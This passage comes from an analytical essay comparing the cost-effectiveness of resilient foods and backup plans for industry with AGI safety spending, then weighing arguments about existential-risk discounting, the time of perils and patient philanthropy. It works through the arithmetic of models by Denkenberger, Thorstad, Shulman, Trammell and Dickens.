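The averages are also a problem because they depend mostly on a small share of the runs. Sandberg's range for industry implies an average of roughly 2 in a million, so a ratio of 0.2 puts the average for AGI safety at around 10 in a million, twice the top of its 90% range. Fewer than one run in twenty must therefore supply most of that average. The ranges in the food study lead to the same conclusion.

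### How the models value an AI safety researcher

The AGI half of the food model starts with an estimate of the risk. One method takes a 16% total existential risk over the next hundred years and attributes 26% of it to AGI, which gives about 4%. Another estimates the loss from AGI directly, at 8%. The model gives the 4% estimate two thirds of the weight, so the combined figure is a little over 5%.

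It then assumes that about 500 people will be working on AGI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. That is an average of 0.006% for each of the 500 extra researchers. Under logarithmic returns, the first averts about 1.4 times the average (exactly 1/ln 2). Each recruit also draws other people into the field, so hiring one eventually adds 2.3 people. Multiplying all this together gives a reduction in existential risk of about ten in a million for one more researcher. A career costs $6 million, so $1 million buys a reduction of about 1.7 in a million. Five hundred careers cost $3 billion, which matches the margin in the table.

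The ratios in the food study imply a much higher figure, around 25 in a million. One possible cause is the number of researchers, which the model draws from a bell curve with a 5% chance of falling below 90. Unless the curve is cut off, it also has about a 2% chance of falling below zero. The model divides by this number, so a run that draws a number close to zero, such as 0.5, makes one more researcher look extremely valuable. If a few such runs have inflated the average for AGI safety, the ratios in the table are too low and understate the value of the backup plans relative to AGI safety.

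Several of the inputs are out of date. The food study put spending on AGI safety at about $10 million a year and concluded that resilient foods should get more than that in the near term. Since then, Kairos, one group that recruits and trains people for AI safety, has raised $50 million for two years. In *ALLFED emergency appeal* (2025), Denkenberger put his organisation's yearly needs, roughly $1.6 million, at less than 1% of what effective altruists give to AI safety, which implies at least $160 million a year for AI safety. If a career lasts forty years, the model's $6 million comes to $150,000 a year. At that rate, $160 million would employ more than a thousand people, while the model's range for the whole field was 90 to 1,000. Doubling the size of the field halves the value of the next researcher and so doubles every ratio in the table.

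Shorter AI timelines have the opposite effect. AGI would cut short the useful life of a food plan, which is twenty years in the survey version and about seventy-five in Sandberg's. If AGI arrives ten years after the plan is ready, the survey ratios halve. Sandberg's ratios fall to less than a seventh of their former size, so the last dollar spent on food in his version goes from 4 times as good as AGI safety to about half as good. A donor would also pay a safety researcher for ten years before AGI arrived instead of forty, which makes AI safety about four times cheaper, though recruits would have less time to bring in others.

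The 26% share was odd even when the study came out. The study's justification is that many researchers consider AGI the dominant existential risk, but a dominant risk would presumably make up more than a quarter of the total. Raising the share to a half would nearly double the 4%.

The many corrections shift the levels in the table in different directions, so the levels are no longer much of a guide to how resilient foods compare with AI safety. The pattern across each row comes from the logarithmic curve and the two spending totals, so it doesn't depend on the corrections.

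### Where the logarithmic curve comes from

The studies take the assumption from Cotton-Barratt, who argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2014) that, over some middle range of spending, it roughly describes any area with many unrelated problems. To explain why, Cotton-Barratt supposes in a companion essay that the costs of solving the problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that expensive problems are on average no more valuable than cheap ones. Then there are about as many problems costing $1 million to $2 million as costing $2 million to $4 million. If people solve the cheap ones first, solving each group costs about twice as much as solving the one before but does the same amount of good.

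The result does not depend much on the order of work. Returns are still roughly logarithmic if people know enough to do the best-value work first. If they know nothing and work on everything at once, the value of further spending falls a little more slowly. In one of his examples, an area has a hundred equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling the work done from 1,000 units to 2,000 then cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. With two hundred problems, the factor is 1.9.

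A similar argument applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. If nobody can tell whether solving it will take $1 million or $1 billion, each doubling of spending has about the same chance of success. An essay for the Global Priorities Project suggests applying this argument when no tenfold range of costs, such as $10 million to $100 million, seems more than 30% likely to contain the true cost. The returns are logarithmic only in expectation, since the money either solves the problem or doesn't.

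Some data fit logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher noticed in the 1970s that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries was growing linearly while the resources going into science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt notes that running out of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason.

None of these examples is about existential risk, and Cotton-Barratt says the argument does not hold at the very start and very end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. The number of contributors is a crude measure of progress, but resilient foods are a very new field, so the square root is worth trying.

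If the good done is k × √M, then as spending rises from M₀ to M₁, the next dollar is worth (√M₁ + √M₀) / (2√M₀) times the average. For food, going from $1 million to $100 million, that is 5.5 instead of 21, and the last dollar is worth 55% of the average instead of a fifth. Both are closer to the average because returns diminish more slowly on this curve. For industry, the multiple for the next dollar drops from 52 to about 9. If the average for industry stays at the value Sandberg's inputs give, the next dollar is about twice as good as spending on AGI safety, instead of twenty times.

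Denkenberger and colleagues report that they had to set three to five of the most important inputs for food to pessimistic values at once before AGI safety came out ahead. For the next dollar spent on industry, they had to do this with seven inputs in the poll version and four in Sandberg's. These results are reassuring about the inputs, but the tests did not vary the logarithmic curve.

### What counts as already spent

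With a logarithmic curve, the value of the next dollar grows without limit as past spending approaches zero. If people had spent $10,000 on backup plans for industry before the study instead of $100,000, the next dollar would be worth about 370 times the average instead of 52, even though the radios and hand tools would be the same. The multiple of 5,000 in the table depends a good deal on how little work had been done before, and the value of that work was estimated by people guessing what their own volunteer time was worth.

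The ratio also depends on which earlier spending is counted. Companies have spent money on mushrooms and on bacteria that feed on natural gas. According to the food study, tens of millions of dollars of this could have paid for work that disaster planners would otherwise have had to fund. If $30 million of it counts and donors then spend another $100 million, the next dollar is worth 2.3 times the average dollar, compared with 21 times if the companies' spending is left out.

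The paper argues in reply that some extremely cheap steps remain, and that donors should fund these first. One is to prepare to use mass media and social media after a disaster to tell the right people about resilient foods. Even without further research, civilisation might be more likely to survive if leaders simply knew that such foods exist. This is a good argument, and stronger than the formula, because people can check it against particular projects.

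Returns may also rise before they fall. The food study estimates that a pilot plant for a new chemical process costs around $10 million, and an unfinished plant produces no food. A donor who pays the first $1 million achieves nothing unless others provide the remaining $9 million. In that case, the next dollar is worth less than the average dollar, however little the field has spent, and the sensible choices are to fund the whole plant or wait until someone can.

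Much of the remaining work on resilient foods can be funded in smaller pieces. In November 2025, ALLFED published a list of what further donations would buy. It included $30,000 for student projects on converting cars to run after a collapse of infrastructure, $80,000 for research on surviving a nuclear war that also destroys industry, and $100,000 to grow crops in chambers that imitate a nuclear winter. Field trials of crops in such conditions would cost $200,000 to $600,000. A small donor could pay for one of these projects outright, but not for converting a paper factory to make food, which ALLFED proposed as a pilot in 2021.

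### The multiple today

Past spending has since risen above $1 million. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum, ALLFED had received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on which grants to make. By early 2025 ALLFED's budget was about $1.6 million a year. It then lost much of its funding as donors moved towards AI, and it halved its staff and programmes. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants to ALLFED of $581,000, with up to $92,000 more in matching funds.

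These figures suggest a total of perhaps $5 million to $8 million by the end of 2026, though nobody seems to have added up the spending, and some of it was on industry. If $7 million counts towards food, the next dollar is worth about 5 times the average of the remaining $93 million. With Sandberg's smaller budget, the multiple falls from 11 to about 3. If nothing else in the models changes, the next dollar for food is now about 57 times as good as one for AGI safety in the survey version, down from 400, and about 14 times as good with Sandberg's inputs, down from 100.

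Early spending is sometimes valuable mainly because it attracts later spending, but donors have little reason to expect much of this effect for resilient foods. In 2021 ALLFED said it could use about $100 million over five years, but the first few million did not attract the rest, and it received a small fraction of the total.

Denkenberger now makes a more modest claim than the one in the table. He describes the next dollar for resilience as "competitive with AI safety" and says he has always thought AI safety should get more money in total.

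### How much money a high ratio can justify

Both statements can be true because, under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. If the next dollar for food is 400 times as good as one for AGI safety when people have spent $1 million on food, the advantage disappears once they have spent $400 million. That is still far less than the $3 billion the model assumes for AGI safety.

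The same calculation gives about $100 million for food with Sandberg's inputs and $500 million for industry in the poll version, but only $2 million for industry with Sandberg's inputs. With those inputs, the next dollar for industry does twenty times as much good as a dollar for AGI safety, but the starting point is $100,000, so the advantage runs out after 4% of the $50 million budget. Denkenberger and colleagues still call the $50 million plan competitive with AGI safety in this version because it does more good often enough, though on average its last dollar does a twentieth as much good.

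Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, ask how far this applies to existential risk as a whole. The usual case for longtermism (the view that the far-future effects of what people do today matter most) compares the next dollar for existential risk with the next dollar for something else, so it might not hold after a thousandfold increase in spending.

In their example, the world spends 0.001% of its income, or about $1 billion a year, on existential risk and the rest on consumption. Returns to both are logarithmic. Suppose first that the next dollar spent on existential risk does ten times as much good as giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year. The best level of spending on existential risk is then about 0.25% of world income. This is 250 times the present level, not ten times, because the ideal allocation also shares consumption equally. Everyone would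 then have around $12,500 a year, and an extra dollar would do 1/25 as much good for them as for someone living on $500.

If the next dollar does 10,000 times as much good, the best level of spending is about 71% of world income, which leaves everyone with around $3,600 a year. Greaves and Tarsney say that some longtermists put the true multiple at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more. They consider the whole range reasonable because estimates of how many future lives are at stake differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

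They call the evidence for logarithmic returns far from conclusive, and they doubt that people would accept a society that spent most of its income on reducing existential risk. They find it somewhat more plausible that returns to narrow work, such as arms control or AI safety research, diminish quickly. If so, after fairly modest spending, the best ways to lower the risk might be better government, better education and a healthy economy, which people would want anyway.

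Both camps can agree that the world should spend more on existential risk than it does now. They disagree about how much more, and comparing uses of the next dollar can't settle that.

### Starting now without spending everything now

A donor may do best to spend some of the money now even when spending all of it now would be a mistake. With Sandberg's inputs, finishing the whole industry plan a year sooner looked like a clear mistake, because it saved only 0.7 millionths of humanity's potential per $1 million of lost return, and the donor in the invented example could save ten millionths elsewhere. But if the gain from that extra year also follows the logarithmic curve, the first dollar saves about 55 millionths per $1 million of lost return, and the last saves about a tenth of a millionth. The gain per $1 million of lost return stays above ten millionths until total spending reaches about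 $550,000. So on the least favourable of the four sets of inputs, the donor should spend roughly $450,000 at once and leave the rest of the $50 million invested.

For food with Sandberg's inputs, the last dollar saves about 11 millionths, so spending the whole budget quickly is barely better than the alternative. In the survey version for food and the poll version for industry, the last dollar saves more than 80 millionths, so the donor should spend everything as soon as people can use it well. All four versions support starting now, but with very different first-year budgets.

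This weakens the advice in both studies to spend most of the money within a few years. A high value for the next dollar doesn't justify that, because each further dollar is worth less as more is spent. The last dollar would also have to be worth a lot, and its value depends on k. The two sets of inputs for industry give values of k that differ by a factor of more than 200.

Given this uncertainty, the first money could go toward finding out whether the rest is worth spending, as Denkenberger and colleagues suggest. Testing the industry instructions on untrained people would help show whether the conference audience or Sandberg was closer to right about how much harm preparation can avert. Trials like these cost little compared with the full plan and provide some protection even if the results are disappointing.

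Spending in stages also delays a smaller share of the protection than of the money. If returns are logarithmic and spending rises from $1 million to $100 million, the first $9 million of the increase provides half the added protection. A donor who spends that $9 million now and holds the other $90 million for a year gets that half immediately and, at 5% interest, still earns $4.5 million.

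## Does lowering risk now still matter if later risk stays high?

A food plan that gets humanity through a nuclear winter in 2035 does little for the far future if an engineered virus kills everyone in 2150. The long-run value of early spending depends on later risks, and a donor today can do little about most of them. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) presented a simple model in which the value of lowering existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and asked what would make it vast. The philosopher David Thorstad has since used the model to argue against the usual case for reducing existential risk.

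### The simple model

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, which makes the expected value of the future

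v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk stays at 20% per century, a little above Ord's estimate of one in six, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century, compared with 999 times if risk stays at 0.1%.

Suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risk as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. So the gain is

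f × r × v/r = f·v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. When r is higher, the donor removes more danger but saves a shorter expected future, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Cutting the risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century's value, whether it falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's value.

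If the donor makes the same cut a century later, it helps only if humanity is still around, so it is worth (1 − r)·f·v, or 0.8·f·v at 20% risk. Waiting a century loses a fifth of the value, but money invested at 5% a year grows about 130-fold in that time. Waiting is therefore better unless the same cut becomes more than a hundred times as expensive. Nobody can count on a fund lasting a hundred years, but the comparison shows that the long-run case for hurrying is weak if risk never falls.

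A dollar might instead reduce risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Reducing risk is then less valuable when risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v. In *High risk, low reward*, the version he published in 2023, Thorstad concludes that believing existential risk is high tends to weaken the case that reducing it has astronomical value.

He also considers futures in which each century is worth more than the last. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by 10% gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. But growth also reduces the loss from waiting. The same cut made a century later keeps 96% of its value, because most of the value it protects lies in later centuries.

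### If risk is about to fall

The result changes under the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is worth v/0.001, or 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by 0.2f, for a gain of 200·f·v. A century later, the risk is only 0.1%, so the same fractional cut gains f·v if humanity gets that far. The chance of that is 80%, so the average gain is 0.8·f·v.

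| | Cut made this century | Same cut made next century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk in every century | f·v | 0.8·f·v |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 200·f·v | 0.8·f·v |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 160·f·v | 160·f·v |

In the middle row, waiting a century divides the value by 250. Investment growth of 5% a year would not make up for that. Growth of 6% would, but only if cutting a tiny risk by a tenth cost no more than cutting a large one by a tenth.

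In the bottom row, a cut in the second dangerous century is worth almost exactly as much as a cut in the first, because humanity has to survive both to reach the safe ones. (Thorstad's text puts the value of a 10% cut in this case at 160 centuries, but his formula and table give 16.) A longer dangerous period lowers the value of any one cut. A 10% cut now gains 2.8v if the period lasts ten centuries, but only 0.1v if it lasts fifty. In Thorstad's analogy, someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but someone who faces that chance every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

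A time of perils is a reason to spend before the danger passes, though not necessarily today. Suppose the danger is the same in each remaining year, and protection lasts until the danger is over. A year's delay then loses about 1% of the protection if a hundred years remain, and 10% if ten years remain. The money would earn 5% in that year, so the break-even point is about twenty years. Donors who expect the danger to end sooner than that should spend now, even if protection never gets more expensive. Those who expect it to last a century need another reason to spend now.

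### Reductions that last

Early spending might also lower risk for good. If a donor could cut the risk by a fraction f in every century from now on, the gain would be

f/(1 − f) × v/r

At 20% risk, a lasting 10% cut gains about 0.56v, compared with 0.1v for a cut that lasts one century. A lasting 90% cut gains 45v. These gains are modest for something as ambitious as changing the risk in every future century. Removing all risk for N centuries gains only N·v if the risk then returns to its old level.

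If risk is 20% per century, delaying a lasting cut in risk by a century loses a fifth of its value, the same share as for a temporary cut. A lasting cut is worth more than a temporary one whether the money is spent now or later, so permanence favours spending now only if the opportunity will pass. For example, countries might be able to agree to ban a weapon before anyone has built it but not afterwards. The strongest long-run case for early spending therefore requires either that risk will soon fall or that the money can buy a lasting reduction that later money could not.

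The forum essay *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises a doubt about both. Lowering the chance of extinction before 2050 might, in the extreme, only mean that the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. Nobody who works on existential risk has that in mind, but the essay argues that they have assumed lasting effects without giving evidence for them. This is a fair complaint about some work, such as preventing one accidental missile launch, which leaves all the missiles in place. But if the danger really is about to end, it is enough to survive until it does.

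### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds none of them convincing.

One proposed reason for risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord have both hoped. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large and rapid fall. He considers greater unity between countries as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, and he thinks risk would have to fall by a far larger factor.

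Another argument is that humanity will become richer. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, people in rich societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The model's result also holds only if societies spend the right amount on safety, and pessimists think they spend far too little.

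The last is that humanity will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a small colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

He leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a large omission, because several of his critics think this argument is the strongest available.

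### How likely does the fall have to be?

In a reply quoted in the reference entry *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman says existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop biological attacks, local production could let economies regrow after a disaster, and well-behaved AI could block dangerous AI and enforce arms treaties for billions of years. Shulman puts the chance of reaching this stable state above 50% and believes Ord does too. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, but he argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if people are almost certain that such a state will never come.

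The arithmetic supports him. If there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, a cut now gains (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1)·f·v, or about 21·f·v, compared with 0.8·f·v for a cut a century later. If the chance of that fall is only 1%, a cut now still gains about 3·f·v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the author said it was a subjective judgement.

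Thorstad answers that even a small probability needs an argument. Few quantities rise sharply, drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever, so without a specific reason to expect this of risk, he would put the chance below one in a million. At that probability, the hypothesis adds practically nothing to the value of reducing risk now. But such confidence about technology centuries from now seems hard to justify, particularly after setting AI aside. A commenter on the forum version of his paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that risk must have been low for most of human history. Anyone who thinks it is high now has already accepted one big change, and a second, back to low risk, is not obviously much less likely than risk staying high.

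However, some kinds of uncertainty don't strengthen the case for lowering risk now. Shulman cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that someone unsure which discount rate is right should discount the very distant future at close to the lowest plausible rate. By the same logic, a small chance that risk stays low forever makes the future very valuable on average, but it doesn't make a cut in today's risk very valuable.

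Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f·v in either case, so the expected gain is also f·v. Multiplying f by the average risk (about 10%) and the average value of surviving (about 500v) gives 50·f·v, which is fifty times too much because the high risk and the long future occur in different possible worlds. A commenter in the same thread warns against this mistake. Early spending has very high long-run value only in worlds that are dangerous now and safe later, so donors need to estimate the probability of those worlds in particular.

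### Small cuts in total risk

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) makes a related criticism of Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposes that Earth could support 10 million billion future lives over the next billion years. If so, lowering existential risk by even a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

Thorstad replies that the improvement needed is large. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk has to average less than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than most pessimists' estimates of the risk today, and it has to stay that low for ten million centuries. People alive now can't ensure this, because a single generation that ran a 10% risk would need 100,000 later generations with no risk at all to bring the average down to one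 in a million.

This is a good objection if risk would otherwise stay high. But if the danger is temporary and later risk will be very low anyway, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point does achieve about what Bostrom claims.

The estimated cost of saving lives by reducing risk now depends heavily on whether later risk stays high. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a stylised $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%. With their highest estimate of that risk, 2% per century, the programme saves a year of human life for about 13 cents. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk per century from all causes and a programme that lowers risk only in this century, which raises the cost to $250 per year of life. That is above the $100 or so that he uses as a benchmark for the best global health charities. If the total risk instead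 fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the cost would be about $1.25.

### Percentages of the future's value

The studies of resilient foods, lost industry and AI safety avoid most of this dispute by stating harms as percentages of far-future potential. If $1 million saves 40 millionths of that potential through food plans and 10 millionths through safety research, the food plans do four times as much good. Because both figures are shares of the same total, that ratio holds whether the future is worth five centuries or a thousand centuries.

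It doesn't cancel so neatly between dates. A later reduction in risk matters only if humanity survives until then, and its value is a share of whatever potential remains at that point. The amount of risk left to remove may also have changed. A programme that halves existential risk lowers it by ten percentage points when the risk is 20%, but by only 0.05 points when the risk is 0.1%. A donor who expects $1 million to remove a five-in-a-million risk in twenty years, as in the earlier invented example, has already assumed that plenty of risk will remain.

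The acceleration values for food and industry have the same limitation. They can show that a year of readiness is worth more than a year of AI safety work done at the same time. To show that it is worth more than work done in thirty years, a donor also needs a forecast of the risk in thirty years.

### What people alive today would gain

A catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone alive, which would be terrible even without counting the loss of future centuries. Thorstad concedes that the benefits to the present generation alone may justify the cost of some work on existential risk, citing an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley.

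Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance, or 1.85% per decade, of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume this would lower the chance of such a disaster during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

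That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. The benefit is $1.27 trillion at $7 million per life saved, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses to value small reductions in the risk of death. Discounting it at 7% a year for the full ten years leaves $646 billion. Some of this would go to people not yet born, but the roughly $510 billion that would go to Americans already alive is still more than the cost. If the reduction is 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, and the other inputs are less cautious, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

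The 0.1 is the weak point because it is a judgement, not based on any trial or record. Counting only people alive today, the programme breaks even if it removes about 4% of the decade's risk. If the risk is a tenth as large as estimated, the programme has to remove about 42% of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

If the argument works, it changes the timing question because the benefit no longer depends on what happens in later centuries. Spread evenly over the decade, the programme costs $40 billion a year and saves about 18,000 American lives a year, worth $127 billion at the same $7 million each. A government that skips a year keeps its $40 billion and earns perhaps $2 billion in interest, but it can't later protect the people who were at risk that year. It could add the $42 billion to the next year's budget, but that budget would already fund the best projects. This favours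 starting now and paying for protection every year the danger lasts, whether or not it will end soon.

The argument is weaker for a private donor. Cutting the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points would bring that down to $16,000, still well above MacAskill's figure of about $3,500 for bednets. A donor who cares only about people alive today should leave most of this programme to governments, and pay for the cheapest parts or for persuading governments to adopt the rest. Shulman and Thornley recommend such persuasion, and they think it could achieve almost as much for the long-term future as a policy designed around future generations. The main exceptions are measures such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. These would save few of the people alive today, so the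 case for building them early still depends on how much risk comes afterwards.

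## What is gained by investing the money and giving later?

The economist Philip Trammell argues that a donor who cares equally about people living in 2030 and 2330 should usually invest. This strategy, known as patient philanthropy, means growing charitable money for a long time in order to give more, or give better, later. A government that wants to protect people alive today has to spend while they are alive, but this donor has no such deadline.

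### Buying the future cheaply

Part of the return investors want compensates them for impatience, the preference for having things sooner, which economists call pure time preference. It made up 0.5 percentage points of the old British discount rate of 3.5%. An impartial donor has no reason to count it. If markets paid 3.5%, this donor would need only 3% to be willing to wait, and after a century the investment would be worth about 60% more than if it had grown at 3%.

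Most people undervalue the future, so anyone who doesn't can buy benefits for future people at a discount. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concludes that under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, replies that the poor can invest too. If a donor gives them $10 billion today and they put it in an index fund at 7% a year, they or their heirs will have $8.68 trillion by 2126, exactly what the donor could have given them by investing the money and waiting. Trammell answers that the recipients would save too little, because they also prefer the present and care less about distant descendants than about themselves. He thinks donors should do what is best for people and their descendants together, which means being more patient than those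 people want to be. Someone who thinks the poor should decide for themselves how much to save will reject this step of the argument.

Bouchard also argues that saving a life may become much more expensive. At $3,500 a life, $1 million saves about 285 lives now. Invested at 7%, it would grow to $868 million by 2126. But if poor countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $9 million, and the money would save only about 96. Trammell doubts that every poor country will catch up. He imagines a country that would stay poor for 200 years without help. Spending $1 million there now has a 1% chance of starting growth, and investing it for a century first has a 4% chance. Waiting halves the years of benefit but quadruples the chance of success, so it does twice as much expected good. He also says that his advice applies to the marginal dollar, and that the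 best amount to spend on global poverty today is well above zero.

### How much to spend each year

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how someone should spread spending over time. For a donor who is the only funder of a cause, his model gives

s = [δ + (η − 1) × r] / η

Here s is the share of the fund to spend each year, r is the yearly return after inflation, and δ is the philanthropic discount rate, which doesn't include impatience. η describes how fast extra spending within a year loses value. Doubling that year's spending divides the value of the next dollar by 2 to the power η. If η is 1, returns to each year's spending are logarithmic and the formula simplifies to s = δ, so the share to spend doesn't depend on the investment return. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the donor richer and so able to spend more today, and the two effects cancel.

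With a $100 million fund, a return of 5%, a discount rate of 0.5% and an η of 1, a patient donor would spend $500,000 in the first year, and the fund would grow by about 4.5% a year. After fifty years it would hold about $900 million and pay out $4.5 million a year. A foundation that started with the same money and spent 5% a year would stay the same size and pay out $5 million every year, so the patient fund's annual spending would overtake the foundation's a little after year fifty. Nobody has measured η for existential risk, and if it were 2, the patient donor should spend 2.75% a year from the start, more than five times as much.

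The benefits come very late. At a discount rate of 0.5%, half the total weight falls on good done more than 139 years from now. In the example with an η of 1, the patient donor would rather give up 99% of the fund than be forced to spend 5% a year. This is why Trammell is interested in laws that make charitable funds pay out a minimum share, such as a 2021 US Senate bill that would have covered donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for later giving). But the calculation assumes 5% returns for centuries. The example fund would hold about $54 trillion after three hundred years, and it would be large enough to push down its own returns long before then.

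### Letting impatient funders go first

Most causes have several funders. Suppose another foundation also has $100 million for the same cause and spends the 5% it earns each year, whatever anyone else does. The patient donor would like total spending this year to be 0.5% of the combined $200 million, or $1 million, but the other foundation is already spending $5 million. The patient donor should therefore spend nothing until 0.5% of the combined money exceeds $5 million, which takes about 45 years. A donor who starts with $1 million has to wait about 140 years.

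Trammell gives a similar rough estimate of about fifty years for two funders of equal size in a narrow cause. For raising human consumption in general, he thinks the wait might be on the order of a thousand years, because patient donors would first have to own a large part of the world's wealth. He admits that a fund would probably never reach that point, but still thinks the policy does the most good on average. In the 2020 paper, a patient donor who is rich enough can also pay less patient funders to spend later.

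This argument may not apply to reducing existential risk. Ramsey's formula suits spending that benefits people only in the year it is made, such as cash for the poor, whereas a treaty or a safety technique may protect people for decades. The people who fund work on existential risk may already be unusually patient, in which case there is no impatient majority among them to correct for.

### Dickens's models for existential risk

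Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, built a set of models to see how far the patient argument carries over. In the simplest, a donor spends everything now or everything in a century, nobody else spends anything, and reductions in risk are permanent. One unit of money halves the yearly risk p, and x units reduce it to

p / (1 + x)

In this model, the donor should wait whenever the yearly investment return is higher than the yearly risk of extinction. The expected length of the future is roughly one divided by the yearly risk, or (1 + x)/p. Later units of money remove less risk than the first did, but each adds the same amount of expected future, so a large fund does not face diminishing returns. The value of waiting therefore depends only on how much the money grows and whether people survive to use it.

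Dickens averaged a collection of published estimates and got an existential risk of 0.23% a year. At that rate, humanity has a 79% chance of surviving a century, during which money invested at 5% a year grows about 131-fold. Waiting a century to give then does roughly a hundred times as much good as giving now. Even at 0.71% a year, the highest best guess in the collection, waiting does more than sixty times as much good.

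The same reasoning applies in every later century, so the donor never spends anything. Dickens points out that a fund that waited long enough would own a large share of the world, and the model's assumptions would then no longer hold. It is reasonable to stop trusting the model at that point, but then a donor can't use it to decide when to stop waiting.

Other assumptions change the result. If life keeps getting better, waiting looks better still, as it does in Thorstad's model. If other people will spend a lot later, giving now looks better, because it helps humanity survive to benefit from their efforts. Dickens assumes a risk of 0.2% a year, a budget of $1 billion, and a cost of $10 million to halve the risk. If nobody else spends anything, waiting is better at any return above 0.2%. If others will spend $100 billion in a century, the return must exceed 3.2%, and if they will spend $1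 trillion, it must exceed 5.5%. But if halving the risk costs $100 billion, others would have to spend about $100 trillion to have that effect.

Gifts may also attract more donors. If this effect lasts a fixed number of years after each gift, it barely affects when to give, because a later gift would attract donors too. An effect that compounds forever favours giving now, and Dickens's numerical runs suggested that growth of more than 1% a year would usually be enough to do so, though he did not entirely trust the program.

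When protection wears off after a century, even unlimited money can only bring one century's risk down to zero. Spending x times the cost of halving the risk lowers it from p to p/(1 + x), so after the donor has spent enough to halve the risk, the next dollar removes only a quarter as much as the first. A donor who can divide the money should therefore spend some in every period. If the donor must choose a single date, giving now is better once the budget is more than 2.7 times the cost of halving the risk, however high the investment return.

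Dickens finds that the models as a group do not strongly favour either option, and that the probability of extinction has little effect on the answer. He guesses, with weak confidence, that donors should spread their spending over time and probably spend at a fairly high rate, which is nearly the opposite of what the first model alone suggests. His reasons are that some reductions in risk last a long time and that spending brings in new supporters.

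### What the discount rate is made of

Dickens also tried to estimate δ for donors who give no weight to impatience. He warned that his figures were extremely preliminary.

| Reason to discount later spending | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| Superintelligent AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| A government seizes the money | 0% to 0.05% |
| An institution fails or its values change | 0.5% |
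| An individual donor's values change | 10% |
| Opportunities get worse, or better | 10% to −10% |

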